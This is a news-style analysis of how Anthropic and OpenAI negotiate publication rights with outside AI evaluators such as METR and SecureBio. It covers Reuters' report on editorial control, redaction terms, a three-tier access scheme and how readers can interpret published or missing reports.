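In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that as late as 5 October both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

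The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. According to one of Reuters' sources, the companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Watching the evaluators closely could discourage staff from speaking openly to them, and the bar on working at two developers would make it harder for one evaluator to compare companies.

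Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither reply rules out Reuters' account, and Anthropic's confirms part of it.

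Reuters saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the contract defines "confidential" broadly, the company could block much of the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

By 15 October Anthropic had agreed clearer terms with METR. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may question these in public as long as it does not reveal what they cover. These terms go further than those of the August and November reports. If METR objects to a particular redaction, readers know to ask the company about it, even if they don't know what it covers. The November assessment did not test these terms, because it began earlier and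 was separate from the embedded work.

Not every evaluator gets the same rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.
- In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly.
- In the third, which so far includes METR, they have access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

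SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in the first tier in October while it reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. A trial period is understandable for a new partner, but it puts the same pressure on a reviewer to please the company as a contract up for renewal.

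Readers should check the publication terms before reading the findings, and should be careful about drawing conclusions when no report appears. In METR's exercise with four developers in early 2026, METR didn't need any company's approval to publish, but a participant could withdraw without METR disclosing it. If a first-tier evaluator publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is still working, found nothing worth reporting, or did not get approval.
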